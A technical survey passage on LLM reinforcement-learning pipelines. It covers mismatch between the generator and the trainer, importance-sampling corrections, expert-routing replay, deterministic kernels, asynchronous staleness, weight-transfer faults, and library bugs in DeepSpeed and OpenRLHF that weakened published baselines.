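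### Experiments with 16-bit and 8-bit generators

The same group's *On the Rollout-Training Mismatch In Modern RL Systems* (2026) reports tests of TIS at several scales. On Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO's training setup, the two programs' probabilities for a token differed by as much as 1.0, meaning that one program gave a token probability 1 and the other gave it probability 0. TIS improved training in that setup, but it neither helped nor hurt on a 1.5-billion-parameter model with smaller differences. With Qwen2.5-0.5B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, the group compared TIS with the uncapped weight and with the version that changes the denominator of $\rho$, and only TIS worked consistently.

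The group had first tried to shrink the mismatch by computing vLLM's output layer in FP32. This layer turns the model's final hidden state into logits, so its rounding errors directly affect the probabilities. Between 16 and 32, BF16 numbers are 0.125 apart, so rounding can move a logit in that range by up to 0.0625 and change the token's odds by about 6%. The patch helped, but a gap remained because a more precise output layer cannot undo errors from earlier layers. MiniMax made the same change for its M1 model and reported that it eased the instability.

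If reweighting can handle a mismatch, an engineer might accept a larger one in exchange for speed. Generation took about 70% of the training time in the 32-billion-parameter run, and a generator runs faster with 8-bit numbers. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2025) describe experiments in which 8-bit rollouts without TIS clearly lowered accuracy. With TIS, 8-bit rollouts matched 16-bit rollouts with TIS and did better than 16-bit rollouts without it. NVIDIA also found that 8-bit rollouts with TIS matched a 16-bit baseline on Qwen3-8B-Base, even when the generator used 8-bit numbers for attention and its stored context as well.

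*AIS* (2026) varies the strength of the correction from batch to batch. It argues that the mismatch helps exploration early in training and hurts only later, when the policy is more certain. The method matched 16-bit results on most tasks and generated text 1.5 to 2.76 times as fast. If generation takes 70% of a step, that shortens the whole step by 23% to 45%.

Reweighting doesn't always prevent collapse. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, truncation and masking sometimes only postponed it.

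### Long responses

A token's weight corrects for the difference in that token's probability given the text before it. But the generator also sampled that text, and the trainer's policy might have produced different text. Correcting for this too requires the ratio for the whole response, which is the product of its token ratios.

This product is unbiased but very noisy. Suppose a response has 10,000 tokens and the two programs' log-probabilities differ on each token by a random amount with standard deviation 0.02. No token's ratio comes near a cap of 2, so token-level TIS changes almost nothing. But if the differences are independent and normally distributed, the ratio for the whole response has a median of 0.14 and a variance of about 54, so a few responses get most of the weight.

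The documentation of the training library Swift gives a formula for the effective sample size, which is the share of the samples that really contribute:

$$\text{ESS}=\frac{1}{\mathbb{E}\big[(w/\mathbb{E}[w])^2\big]}$$

In this example the effective fraction of the batch is 0.018, so 1,024 rollouts have an effective sample size of about 19. Capping each response's ratio at 2 affects only 9% of responses and raises the effective sample size to about 340, but it also removes more than half of the total weight. With 20,000-token responses and no cap, the effective sample size of the whole batch would be less than one.

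Li and Liu (2025) describe the same trade-off in general terms. The bias of token-level weights can grow with the square of the response length, while the variance of response-level weights can grow exponentially. Li and Liu favor capped response-level weights. However, the quadratic growth in bias is a worst case, like the quadratic bound discussed earlier.

Masking is stricter than truncation because it gives a weight of zero to any token or response whose ratio is too extreme. Such a ratio is thought more likely to reflect an error than useful information. IcePop, for example, drops every token whose ratio lies outside a fixed interval. Applying a fixed interval to the total ratio of each response would discard mostly long responses, so some pipelines use the geometric mean of the token ratios instead. A response with a total ratio of 22,000 has a geometric mean of 1.001 if it is 10,000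 tokens long and 1.105 if it is 100 tokens long. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), whose ByteDance team proposed this kind of masking, report that DeepSeek-V3.2 uses it. GSPO also uses the geometric mean, but as the importance ratio that it clips.

Yu and colleagues compared these methods on three mixture-of-experts models. They trained on GSM8K and averaged accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks and three seeds:

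| Method | Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 31.0 | 35.8 | 68.3 |
| Exact token weights | 32.5 | 35.5 | 68.7 |
| TIS with a cap of 2 | 31.4 | 36.0 | 69.1 |
| Token masking (IcePop) | 34.2 | 36.7 | 69.0 |
| Response-level truncation | 32.3 | 36.0 | 69.0 |
| Response-level masking | 31.2 | 36.1 | 68.7 |
| GSPO | 28.9 | 36.5 | 69.2 |
| FP16 | 31.0 | 36.1 | 68.5 |
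| Cap that depends on confidence (CIS) | 34.8 | 37.2 | 69.9 |

The last row, CIS, is the paper's own method. A fixed cap acts mostly on unlikely tokens, which the mismatch affects most, so CIS uses a cap of $1+2.3\,(1-p)$, which is 1.02 for a token with probability $p=0.99$ and 3.07 for one with $p=0.1$. (It treats $1-p$ as at least 0.005 so that rounding in the stored log-probabilities doesn't trigger the cap.) CIS has the highest average on all three models, but many of the gaps between methods are no larger than the spread between seeds. GSM8K answers are short, so the comparison is weak evidence about long reasoning.

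The ablations have larger effects. Lowering the TIS cap from 2 to 1.13, which truncates about as many tokens as CIS does, reduced the first model's average from 31.4 to 8.9. With CIS, adding a lower limit on the weights reduced the same model's average from 34.8 to 6.0. Tightening the limits as a precaution can therefore make a run worse than it would have been with no correction.

### Replaying the choice of experts

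In a mixture-of-experts model, much of the mismatch comes from the router. Suppose the router picks the two highest-scoring of three experts. The generator computes scores of 2.000, 1.001 and 1.000, and the trainer computes 2.000, 1.000 and 1.001. The generator then uses the first and second experts, while the trainer uses the first and third. Differences of only 0.001 in the scores have changed which expert supplies about 27% of the layer's output.

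In *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens. They generated about 20 million tokens with Qwen3-30B-A3B and ran them through the trainer. About 10% of the routing decisions differed, and 94% of tokens went to a different expert in at least one layer. The KL divergence between the two programs was 0.0015, compared with 0.0006 for a dense 8-billion-parameter model.

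Reweighting can't easily correct the mismatch when the policy that generates responses and the policy being trained use different experts for the same token. *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025) treats token-level weights as a first-order approximation to the response-level ratio. This approximation works only while the two policies are close, and using different experts makes their probabilities differ more.

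Ma and colleagues' remedy, rollout routing replay, records which experts the generator used and makes the trainer use the same ones. In the example, the trainer would use the first and second experts but compute their mixing weights (0.73 and 0.27) from its own scores, so that the router continues to receive a gradient. Replay cut the KL divergence to 0.00075 and made large differences about ten times rarer.

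The training runs below used GRPO with one update per batch. The scores are averages over four mathematics benchmarks at each run's best checkpoint.

| Method | After SFT: score | After SFT: collapse | Base model: score | Base model: collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 62.2 | Step 60 | 61.7 | Step 105 |
| TIS | 66.2 | Step 105 | 69.2 | None |
| Replay | 71.8 | None | 70.7 | None |
| Replay and TIS | 70.1 | None | 69.2 | None |

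By the first collapse, the two programs' probabilities differed by more than a factor of two on 10% of tokens. With replay, the share stayed below 0.01%. Replay also prevented a collapse in a software engineering task with many turns, and raised the score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming issues, from 31.8% to 38.6%. The 1.5-point lead over TIS on the base model could be noise, but the difference in stability after SFT is less likely to be.

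Replay reduced training speed by about 3%, but the pipeline also has to store and move the records. Qwen3-30B-A3B uses 8 experts in each of 48 layers, so every token comes with 384 expert IDs. *Miles v0.1* (2026), which describes a production training system, says that replaying the records adds little overhead but carrying them through the pipeline adds a lot.

Replay also introduces a bias, which *Router Drift Control* (2026) analyzes. After an update, the router might choose different experts for a token, but the trainer keeps sending the gradient to the recorded ones, so it improves a version of the model that the generator will not run.

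### Batch-invariant kernels

The second strategy, removing the mismatch, starts with the generator. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that Qwen3-235B produced 80 different answers to 1,000 requests with the same prompt, even though it always chose the most likely token. The 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Richard Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

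Thinking Machines argues that the numerical differences come from changes in batch size, which depends on how many other requests arrive at the same moment. A large batch gives every GPU core whole sums to compute. A small batch would leave some cores idle, so the kernel splits each sum among several cores and adds up the parts, which changes the order of the additions and therefore the rounding. People often blame GPU threads that finish in a random order, but Thinking Machines argues that the usual kernels for generating text don't have this problem.

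Batch-invariant kernels, like those in VeXact, keep the order of additions fixed. Three operations need attention:

- For normalization, each core can handle a whole row, even if this leaves some cores idle.
- For matrix multiplication, the program can use one fixed configuration for all shapes, which cost about 20% of the speed in Thinking Machines' test.
- Attention is harder, because a sum over a long context is too slow without splitting. The kernel can fix the size of the pieces instead of their number. It would always split 1,000 positions into three pieces of 256 and one of 232, rather than sometimes into four pieces of 250.

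With these kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical. A separate speed test on an 8-billion-parameter model took 42 seconds instead of 26.

Removing the mismatch in RL requires both deterministic generation and a trainer that uses the same arithmetic as the generator. Thinking Machines met both requirements in one of three runs it compared on mathematics problems. The run with no correction collapsed around step 318. The run with importance weights and the run with exact agreement both trained smoothly, so reweighting was enough in this case.

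### Two pipelines with matching arithmetic

In November 2025, vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* described a pipeline in which the generator, vLLM, and the trainer, TorchTitan, agree bit for bit. The developers of the two programs checked every kernel used in computing the probabilities, imported vLLM's versions into TorchTitan, and wrote their own gradient code. When they trained Qwen3 1.7B on GSM8K for 100 steps, the measured KL divergence between generator and trainer was exactly 0 throughout, and the reward rose faster and higher than in a run with mismatched kernels. They did not compare the pipeline with TIS.

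The matching run was 2.4 times slower. It also relied on two copies of the model code, one in each program, so a small change to either could bring the mismatch back without an error message.

IsoExec, which the SkyRL team published on vLLM's blog in August 2026, is designed to prevent that. Both programs use the same model definition and the same "execution contract", a file that lists every choice that can affect rounding, such as the kernel for each operation, the number format for running sums and the order of additions. Each program computes a digest of the contract, and the system checks that the digests match. It also rejects any kernel that the developers have not verified for the current number of GPUs.

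The team tested IsoExec on Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, on one machine with eight GPUs. The average training step took 1,534 seconds instead of 1,225, an increase of 25%. The difference in log-probabilities fell sharply, though vLLM promises zero mismatch only for the operations that the contract covers. The reward was no better than with the ordinary pipeline over 50 steps, but 50 steps are too few to test stability, since several of the collapses described earlier came after hundreds of steps.

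Training can collapse sooner. The same post cites a run by the company Fireworks on the model GLM-5.2, in which clipping discarded about 45% of tokens and the reward collapsed around step 20. A run with matching arithmetic clipped no tokens and remained stable.

### Parallel layouts and recurrent layers

Large models are split across many GPUs, and the best split differs between training and generation. If four GPUs share a sum instead of two, each adds a quarter of the numbers instead of half, which changes the rounding. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* presents kernels that avoid this by fixing the order of additions as a tree. IsoExec does something similar. For example, it might always cut a sum into eight parts, add them in pairs, then add the results in pairs until one number remains. Two GPUs would hold four parts each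 and four GPUs would hold two each, but the additions would be the same. IsoExec doesn't yet cover layouts that split the attention calculation along the length of the text.

Recurrent layers pose a different problem, because training and generation use different algorithms. A layer such as Gated DeltaNet, which Qwen3.5 uses in place of much of its attention, keeps a running state. The generator updates this state token by token, while the trainer processes chunks of text in parallel. The two methods are mathematically equivalent, but individual outputs from one layer differed by up to 0.25. TorchTitan's developers made the trainer update the state token by token too, and report that this made mathematics workloads two to three times slower and an agent workload about five times slower.

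IsoExec instead computes the state at the start of every chunk, then runs the token-by-token calculation inside all chunks at once. During generation, it resets the running state at the end of each chunk to match the one computed in training. A training pass through the layer takes 1.43 times as long as with the ordinary algorithm, compared with 4.42 times for the fully sequential version.

### Choosing between them

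For a dense model with short responses, TIS is the sensible default because it adds almost no overhead and seems to do little harm when the mismatch is small. The case for routing replay is stronger with mixture-of-experts models. Reweighting also makes more sense when the generator uses 8-bit numbers or older weights, since the two policies then differ by design. For 8-bit generation, however, LMSYS's *Unified FP8* (2025) reports that running the trainer in the same format removes the part of the mismatch caused by quantization.

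Exact agreement is most useful for debugging and for comparing algorithms. When the difference should be zero, any other value reveals a fault at the first step. With TIS, the same fault would look like a somewhat larger mismatch, and the reweighting would partly hide its effects. A team can debug a pipeline with matching arithmetic on a small model, then switch to faster kernels and TIS for the long run. It should keep logging the mismatch and the share of truncated tokens because, according to vLLM, corrections of this kind were sensitive to their thresholds in the VeXact study.

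## Asynchronous generation and faults in weight transfer

Matching arithmetic only helps if the generator and the trainer also use the same weights. Many pipelines deliberately let the generator fall a few updates behind the trainer because this saves a lot of time. In others, the generator falls behind by accident when the new weights fail to copy and no error message appears.

### Why pipelines generate and train at the same time

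A synchronous pipeline waits for every rollout in a batch before it trains. On reasoning tasks, a few responses take far longer than the rest. *DORA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that the 99th-percentile response was more than ten times as long as the median, both on a public mathematics dataset and in production at the Chinese company Meituan.

Extra GPUs don't help with the last few responses, because the generator writes each one token by token. Suppose eight GPUs generate 512 responses, and all but one finish within 2 minutes while the last takes 20. For 18 minutes, seven GPUs are idle and the eighth is underused, because it works on a single response. Piché, Kamalloo and colleagues (2025) measured a 7-billion-parameter model on one H100 in *PipelineRL* and found that throughput rose almost in proportion to the number of simultaneous responses, up to 128. Discarding the unfinished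 responses would end the wait, but it would also remove the longest chains of reasoning from the training data.

An asynchronous pipeline runs generation and training continuously on separate GPUs. In *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?*, Li, Ling and colleagues (2026) measured 97.0 seconds per training step for a synchronous pipeline on six GPUs and 26.2 seconds for an asynchronous one.

In exchange, the policy learns from rollouts that older weights produced. Engineers call this lag staleness and usually count it in updates. Systems differ in what they do with an unfinished response when new weights arrive:

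- DORA keeps several versions of the weights in the generator at once, on different GPUs, so each response comes from a single version. It limits how many versions can be active.
- AReaL interrupts the response, loads the new weights and continues from the same token. It first discards the KV cache, as *Adaptive Scheduling Pipeline for Multi-Instance Asynchronous Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes. This cache holds intermediate results for the earlier tokens, so that the generator doesn't have to process the whole text again for each new one. AReaL recomputes it with the new weights.
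- PipelineRL also switches weights in the middle of a response, but keeps the old cache to save time.

### Four updates and one response

Suppose a pipeline of the second or third type starts with version 0 of the weights, and each update produces the next version. The generator writes a response of 1,000 tokens:

| While the trainer computes | The generator runs | What happens to the response |
|---|---|---|
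| Update 1 | Version 0 | The generator writes tokens 1–300 |
| Update 2 | Version 1 | The generator writes tokens 301–600 |
| Update 3 | Version 2 | The generator writes tokens 601–1,000, and the response goes into a buffer |
| Update 4 | Version 3 | The trainer learns from the response |

The trainer begins update 4 with version 3, so the tokens are three, two and one versions old, with an average staleness of 1.9. By Li and colleagues' definitions, 0.9 of this built up during generation and 1 while the response waited in the buffer. The training system in *Miles v0.1* counts from the oldest token, which gives 3. With a limit of 2, Miles would drop this response, but a system that uses the average would keep it, so engineers can't simply copy a staleness limit from one system to another.

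The generator has to store each token's log-probability and the version number when it samples the token. By update 4, the generator no longer holds versions 0 to 2, and the numerical mismatch would prevent the trainer from reproducing the values exactly even from saved copies. The trainer also computes each token's probability under version 3, before the update changes the weights.

Suppose token 50 had a probability of 0.20 under version 0 and has 0.30 under version 3. Its advantage is +1 and the upper clipping bound is 1.2. The code could use these numbers in several ways:

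- Decoupled PPO, which AReaL uses, multiplies the token's gradient by 0.30/0.20 = 1.5 to correct for its age. It applies clipping only to the change since version 3, so the clipped ratio starts at 1. Truncated importance sampling has the same form, with a cap on the first factor.
- If the code puts 0.20 in the denominator of the clipped ratio, the ratio is 1.5 before the update has begun. This is above 1.2, so the token gets no gradient.
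- If the code treats 0.30 as the old probability and leaves out the first factor, the ratio is 1 and nothing corrects for the token's age.
- If the code assigns the whole response to version 2, which finished it, and recomputes a probability of 0.28, the correction is 1.07 instead of 1.5.

*Probe the Harness* (Pan, 2026) documents a case of the third kind, in which the code for a baseline took the old probabilities from the trainer instead of the generator. Pan was comparing a new method for stale data with ordinary PPO clipping on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and GSM8K, and sent new weights to the generator only every 96 updates. The PPO baseline reached 73–74% accuracy and then fell below 30% with all three data seeds, while the new method held at 75–77%. The baseline's logged clipped share was exactly zero at every update, even as the KL divergence between generator and trainer climbed to between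 7 and 9 per token. With truncated importance weights based on the generator's stored probabilities, the baseline finished at 76–79%, and the new method no longer had an advantage.

When Pan refreshed the generator every 64 updates, the faulty baseline still finished at 74–78%, so the same mistake could go unnoticed for a long time in a pipeline with ordinary staleness. Pan checks for it by logging the ratio of the current probability to the one the generator stored. A clipped share of zero alongside a growing divergence suggests the fault.

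In another of Pan's programs, a queue was supposed to supply batches that were 32 updates old. While the queue filled, the trainer used the first batch for 33 updates in a row. The logged age of the data was correct throughout. Runs with truncated importance sampling ended with a reward of 0.00, compared with 0.70 when every update got a new batch. Counting distinct batches would have revealed the error, since 100 updates used only 68.

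### How much staleness training tolerates

*AReaL* (2025) reports no loss of performance with rollouts up to eight updates old, and its conference version reports a speedup of up to 2.77 times over synchronous systems with the same number of GPUs. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a staleness limit of 10 that training never reached. *Laminar* (2025) has no fixed limit, and its staleness typically stayed below 3. *INTELLECT-3* (2025) updates the weights while responses are being generated and discards any rollout generated by too many versions of the weights.

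The age of the oldest token is a poor guide to how much stale tokens will harm training. Piché and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 128 GPUs and compared PipelineRL with a conventional pipeline that made 32 updates on each large set of rollouts. PipelineRL reached the same reward about twice as fast, although the researchers partly estimated the conventional pipeline's speed. Some of PipelineRL's tokens were more than 50,000 samples old, or about 49 updates at the batch size of 1,024, but its effective sample size was similar to that of a conventional run with only 8 updates per set, presumably because most tokens were much newer. Conventional training diverged with 64 updates per set.

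Li and colleagues found a larger cost. They trained on mathematics problems and averaged accuracy over six benchmarks, using each run's best checkpoint from the first 300 steps:

| Pipeline | Qwen3-8B, single response | Qwen3-4B, several turns with a code tool |
|---|---|---|
| Synchronous | 41.1% | 45.1% |
| Asynchronous | 36.3% | 29.2% |
| Asynchronous with filtering | 41.3% | 47.9% |

The filter, called PACE, discards finished rollouts when too many are waiting. If the buffer holds 200 and the target is 150, PACE aims to reject a quarter of them. It adds about two seconds to each step. Rejecting the oldest rollouts, though simpler, would often discard long responses to hard problems. PACE therefore penalizes a rollout less for the age it gained during generation if the newer policy still gives its early tokens similar probabilities. Rejection by age alone reached 39.2% in the single-response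 setting.

The unfiltered pipeline may have done badly partly because of its loss function. The loss used the generator's stored probabilities in the clipped ratio and did not correct separately for the age of the tokens, so clipping could stop old tokens from contributing, as with token 50 above. A comparison with decoupled PPO, which makes that correction, would show how much the filter adds. Hu and colleagues, who generate each response with a single version of the weights, report training up to 2.12 times as fast as a synchronous pipeline with no loss in convergence.

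### How the weights reach the generator

Copying the weights is harder than copying a file, because the trainer and the generator split, name and store them differently. In Miles, with the additions that 8-bit weights require, a transfer goes roughly like this:

1. The generator pauses. It can abort unfinished responses, leave them in place, or roll them back and resume them later under the new weights.
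2. The trainer gathers the pieces of each weight matrix from its GPUs.
3. It converts the names and the arrangement of the matrices to those the generator expects.
4. If the generator uses 8-bit numbers, one of the two programs quantizes the weights and computes new scales.
5. The trainer sends the weights in batches of about 512 MB, and the generator loads them.
6. The generator rebuilds any rearranged copies that its kernels use.
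7. It clears or recomputes its caches, records the new version number and resumes.

For a 744-billion-parameter model, Miles took 58 seconds to transfer the weights when it broadcast them to all GPUs and 8.5 seconds when GPUs wrote directly into each other's memory.

Some faults stop the run. According to *WeightBridge* (2026), all workers of one inference engine have to switch weights at the same step, or they may wait for each other forever. *TensorHub* (2026) describes a deadlock in production. The main program sent a stop command to all generators. One generator had locked its weights, and another, which was still starting up, was waiting to read them and could not respond, so the main program waited indefinitely. Faults like this waste GPU time, but the engineer can tell that something is wrong.

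### Parameters that never arrive

A generator may fail to update a weight matrix because the trainer sent it under an unexpected name or because one batch of the transfer was lost. The matrix then keeps its old values. These have the right shape and were correct until recently, so the generator still writes sensible text.

Miles checks the first weight transfer by filling the generator's weights with random numbers beforehand and comparing every matrix with the trainer's copy, bit for bit, afterward. Any matrix that the transfer missed still contains random numbers. The check runs only once, at the start, so it can't catch a fault that appears later, for example after a generator restarts.

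Checksums can cover later transfers. To save time, Miles can send only the bytes that changed, encoded as the XOR of the old and new weights. Applying the change twice restores the old weights. For example, if the old bits are 1010 and the new bits are 1100, the change is 0110. Applying it once gives 1100, and applying it again gives 1010. Miles therefore computes a checksum of the resulting weights and stops the update if the checksum is wrong.

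A version number is weaker evidence, because it shows only that the generator recorded an update. It is still useful when several engines share the work, because if one has older weights, an evaluation can mix answers from two policies into a single score. Miles checks that every engine reports the expected version before running an evaluation on dedicated GPUs.

### Scales and rearranged copies from the old weights

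Zhang (2026), in *End-to-End MXFP8 Reinforcement Learning on Blackwell*, built a pipeline in which both the trainer and the generator use 8-bit weights, and recorded seven faults, five of them silent. In the format Zhang used, each block of 32 numbers shares a scale. If a block's scale doubles and the generator keeps the old one, every weight in that block is half as large as it should be.

Zhang used three checks while training. An audit compares which layers each program runs in 8 bits. A self-check gives a layer random input and compares the kernel's output with that of an ordinary matrix multiplication on the same weights. An alarm stops the run if probabilities are undefined, the KL divergence between generator and trainer exceeds 1, or nearly all responses hit the length limit. The table shows how these checks would handle four of the silent faults. Some entries are based on tests with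 simulated engines or inferred from how a check works.

| Fault | What the run showed | Audit | Self-check | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generator quantized the output layer | Reward of 0 for all 20 steps | Catches it | Misses it | Catches it |
| Generator left some layers in 16 bits | Nothing unusual | Catches it | Misses it | Misses it |
| Generator kept old scales | Accuracy of 0, KL divergence of 7.2 | Misses it | Catches it | Catches it |
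| Generator kept an old arrangement of expert weights | KL divergence of 0.047 instead of 0.002 | Misses it | Catches it | Misses it |

The second fault came from a name-matching rule that was meant to exclude only the router, `mlp.gate`, but also matched `mlp.gate_up_proj`, a large ordinary layer. The audit found the fault only because it checked which weights the running engine held in 8 bits. When it compared the trainer with the configured rule, all 28 layers matched. A stricter limit on the KL divergence would not have caught the fault, because the faulty runs had values of 0.007 to 0.010, within the range of healthy 8-bit pipelines.

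In the fourth case, the self-check measured a relative error of 1.74, compared with about 0.05 for a healthy expert layer. But the self-check can't detect weights that never arrived, because both of its calculations use whatever weights the generator has. Zhang checked for those by comparing the bytes of sampled layers with the trainer's. After seven training steps, only 0.84% of the 8-bit weight bytes had changed, so a generator that still held the initial weights would have looked almost normal.

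One of the seven faults was in the monitoring. The audit ran but printed nothing because another software package had turned off ordinary log messages. A check should therefore report when it passes as well as when it fails.

### Cached states from the old weights

If the generator keeps its KV cache after a weight update, it computes new tokens with the new weights but still uses keys and values computed with the old ones. Piché and colleagues measured the effect by updating the weights repeatedly during responses of up to 2,048 tokens and comparing the resulting text distribution with that of the newest policy. Keeping the cache gave only a slightly higher KL divergence than recomputing it, and both were much closer to the newest policy than text generated entirely with old weights. The stored log-probabilities also remain valid, because they are the ones the generator used to sample.

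This result applies to responses in progress, but generators can also keep the cached states of a shared prompt and reuse them for later requests. If nothing clears that cache, the states could be hundreds of updates old. Laguna's developers reset the cache at every transfer, so it never mixes states from different versions of the weights. A simple test is to run the same prompt with and without the cache after an update and compare the log-probabilities.

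### Gibberish after a resync, and a generator that never updates

Verma's *What Broke & Why* is one author's record of small-budget runs. The entries below refer to public bug reports about particular library versions, so newer versions may behave differently.

On a small budget, the generator and the trainer often share a GPU. vLLM's sleep mode frees GPU memory for the trainer between rounds of generation. Level 1 keeps a copy of the weights in main memory, while level 2 discards them. Verma describes a fault in the RL library veRL in which the generator outputs gibberish after the first weight transfer at level 2. The program copies in the new weights while the old ones still occupy memory, which exceeds vLLM's memory limit. Verma recommends level 1, or a vLLM version that loads weights in place. Comparing the generator's and trainer's log-probabilities on a fixed prompt right after the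 first transfer would catch the fault before it corrupts a batch.

TRL had a fault that gave no warning. When vLLM ran on a shared GPU with sleep mode on, it did not receive the new weights after waking up, and the reward stayed flat. Every rollout came from the initial policy, so the reward would not have risen even if the trainer's copy of the model had been improving.

Evaluating a saved checkpoint from the trainer separately would help to distinguish this fault from a task that is too hard. Checking the logged mismatch between the two programs would also help, because it should return to its usual small value after every transfer. In runs where Pan deliberately sent the generator no new weights for 96 updates, the KL divergence grew by four orders of magnitude. For a quick test, the engineer can make one update with a very large learning rate and check that the generator's probabilities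 change to match the trainer's.

Transferring weights too often is also a problem. Verma describes runs in which vLLM reloaded the weights for every micro-batch, leaving the training GPUs about 5% busy. The suggested remedy is sleep mode, which can cause both of the faults above. Verma therefore advises pinning the library versions and testing a transfer after wake-up before relying on sleep mode.

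### When a machine fails

Machines also fail during large runs. *RobustRL* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that restarts only the part that failed. If a trainer machine breaks, the generators keep working, and a generator machine can replace it. If a generator breaks, its replacement gets the latest weights from another generator.

Failures are harder to detect in reinforcement learning than in pretraining, where an idle GPU usually indicates a problem. A generator may be idle because it is waiting for a tool's result. RobustRL therefore treats five minutes without computation as a failure only on trainer machines, and only during the training phase. For generators, it monitors throughput and then checks whether a machine that is producing no output still responds.

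A restart can also leave the trainer and the generators with different versions of the weights. If the trainer goes back to a checkpoint from ten updates ago, the generators will have newer weights than it does. RobustRL avoids this by saving the weights at every step, which blocks the trainer for less than five seconds. It also transfers weights over direct connections that a new machine can join, instead of the usual broadcast method, which needs a fixed list of machines.

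Chen and colleagues tested RobustRL on 256 GPUs with frequent artificial failures. It spent over 80% of the time on useful training, compared with 60% for a system that restarts the whole job, and finished 8.4% to 17.4% sooner. The advantage would be smaller in a run with fewer failures.

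## Two library bugs that weakened the baselines of a series of papers

A bug that weakens a baseline makes the new method compared with it look better than it is. This happened in several papers on training models to reason. Their baselines relied on DeepSpeed and OpenRLHF, two popular training libraries, and each had a bug that made SFT less effective without raising an error.

### The methods and their baseline

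The standard way to train a reasoning model is to run SFT on expert solutions first and RL afterward. Mixed-policy methods combine the two in a single stage, usually so that the model can still learn from problems it never solves by itself. Yan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance*, introduced one called LUFFY, which adds an expert solution to the model's own rollouts in each group. Other papers proposed variants:

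- ReLIFT collects the problems on which every rollout failed and occasionally runs a step of SFT on expert solutions to them.
- SRFT adds an SFT loss and an RL loss in every batch, with weights that depend on the policy's entropy.
- Prefix-RFT gives the model the beginning of an expert solution and lets it write the rest.
- HPT uses SFT on a problem if all rollouts fail and RL otherwise.

These papers reported that their methods outperformed SFT followed by RL. In April 2026, Alexis Limozin, then a master's student at the Swiss university EPFL, and colleagues traced much of the advantage to bugs in the baselines.

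### The gradients that DeepSpeed dropped

Microsoft's DeepSpeed library spreads training over many GPUs. For every weight, the Adam optimizer typically keeps a 32-bit copy and two running averages. This state takes up 12 bytes per weight, or 84 GB for a 7-billion-parameter model. DeepSpeed can move it to main memory and let the CPU update the weights, which is called offloading. Trainers also save memory by splitting each batch into micro-batches, processing them one at a time, and adding up the gradients before updating the weights.

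DeepSpeed numbers the micro-batches from 0. It should copy the first gradient to the CPU and add each later one to it, but the faulty branch copied a gradient only when the micro-batch number was 0. Limozin explains in the description of the fix, DeepSpeed's *Fix zero 1 and 2 CPU-offloaded gradient norm*, that the code effectively dropped the gradients of all later micro-batches.

Suppose four micro-batches give one weight gradients of −0.2, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3, which average 0.3. If the code counts only the first gradient but still divides by four, the result is −0.05, which is too small and has the wrong sign. Elsewhere, Limozin's group describes the bug as dropping the intermediate micro-batches, which would mean the last one also counted. The result would then be 0.025, which has the right sign but is still far too small.

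The smaller gradient alone would not have slowed training much, because Adam divides each gradient by its typical size. The missing data probably did more harm. With eight micro-batches per update, the optimizer would take steps of nearly the usual size based on only an eighth or a quarter of the examples. Such a run still learns, so the bug is not obvious from its loss curve.

DeepSpeed's developers introduced the bug in September 2024 while fixing another one. DeepSpeed's *Fix gradient accumulation for Z2+offload* explains that in the earlier bug, with four micro-batches, the counter ran from 1 to 4 on the first batch of a run and from 0 to 3 on later ones, and the code copied gradients at the wrong steps. The fix made the numbering consistent but used the wrong condition for copying them. A commenter on the change pointed out the mistake, but it stayed in the library for about a year and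 a half. TRL, OpenRLHF and LLaMA-Factory all build on DeepSpeed, so they had the bug too. It affected only runs that combined offloading with several micro-batches per update.

### An average of averages

OpenRLHF's bug was in the SFT loss. Each GPU computed the average loss over its own tokens, and the optimizer then averaged the gradients from all GPUs. This is correct only if every GPU has the same number of tokens.

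Suppose one GPU has 100 tokens with an average loss of 2.0 and another has 900 tokens with an average loss of 1.0. The total loss is 200 + 900 = 1,100, so the average over all 1,000 tokens is 1.1. OpenRLHF's method gives (2.0 + 1.0)/2 = 1.5, because each token on the first GPU has nine times as much influence on the update as each token on the second. GRPO's averaging over each response causes a similar distortion, but this one depends on how the program happens to distribute the examples across GPUs.

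The corrected code adds up the losses on each GPU, divides by the total number of tokens across all GPUs, and multiplies by the number of GPUs to cancel the later averaging. In the example, the two GPUs get 200/1,000 × 2 = 0.4 and 900/1,000 × 2 = 1.8, which average to 1.1.

The same mistake can occur on a single GPU, including in RL code, if a program averages over micro-batches. NVIDIA's *Loss functions in NeMo RL* illustrates it with a batch of 16 tokens split into micro-batches of 10 and 6. NVIDIA's remedy is to include the token counts of the other micro-batches when calculating the loss for each one. Unsloth and Hugging Face had already published fixes for the problem in gradient accumulation in October 2024.

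### Separating the two bugs

Limozin's group repeated the SFT baseline on Qwen2.5-Math-7B with each combination of fixes, and also in verl, whose SFT code doesn't share either bug. The scores are averages over mathematics benchmarks:

| SFT run | Average score |
|---|---|
| OpenRLHF with both bugs | 48.3 |
| Only the loss averaging fixed | 49.1 |
| Only the optimizer fixed | 53.4 |
| Both fixed | 54.0 |
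| verl | 53.8 |

Fixing the optimizer adds about 5 points, whether or not the loss is also fixed. Fixing the loss adds 0.8 or 0.6 points, depending on whether the optimizer is also fixed. Each reproduction used a single seed, and the three identical GRPO runs mentioned earlier had a standard deviation of about 0.4, so the loss effect could be noise, but the optimizer effect is too large to be. The arithmetic shows that the loss code was wrong, but these runs can't establish how much it lowered the score.

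### How comparing frameworks exposed the faults

The SFT score of 48.3 was suspicious because another program scored 5.5 points higher with what should have been the same training. Without that comparison, 48.3 looks reasonable for SFT. The gap showed that something was wrong, but it didn't show where the error was.

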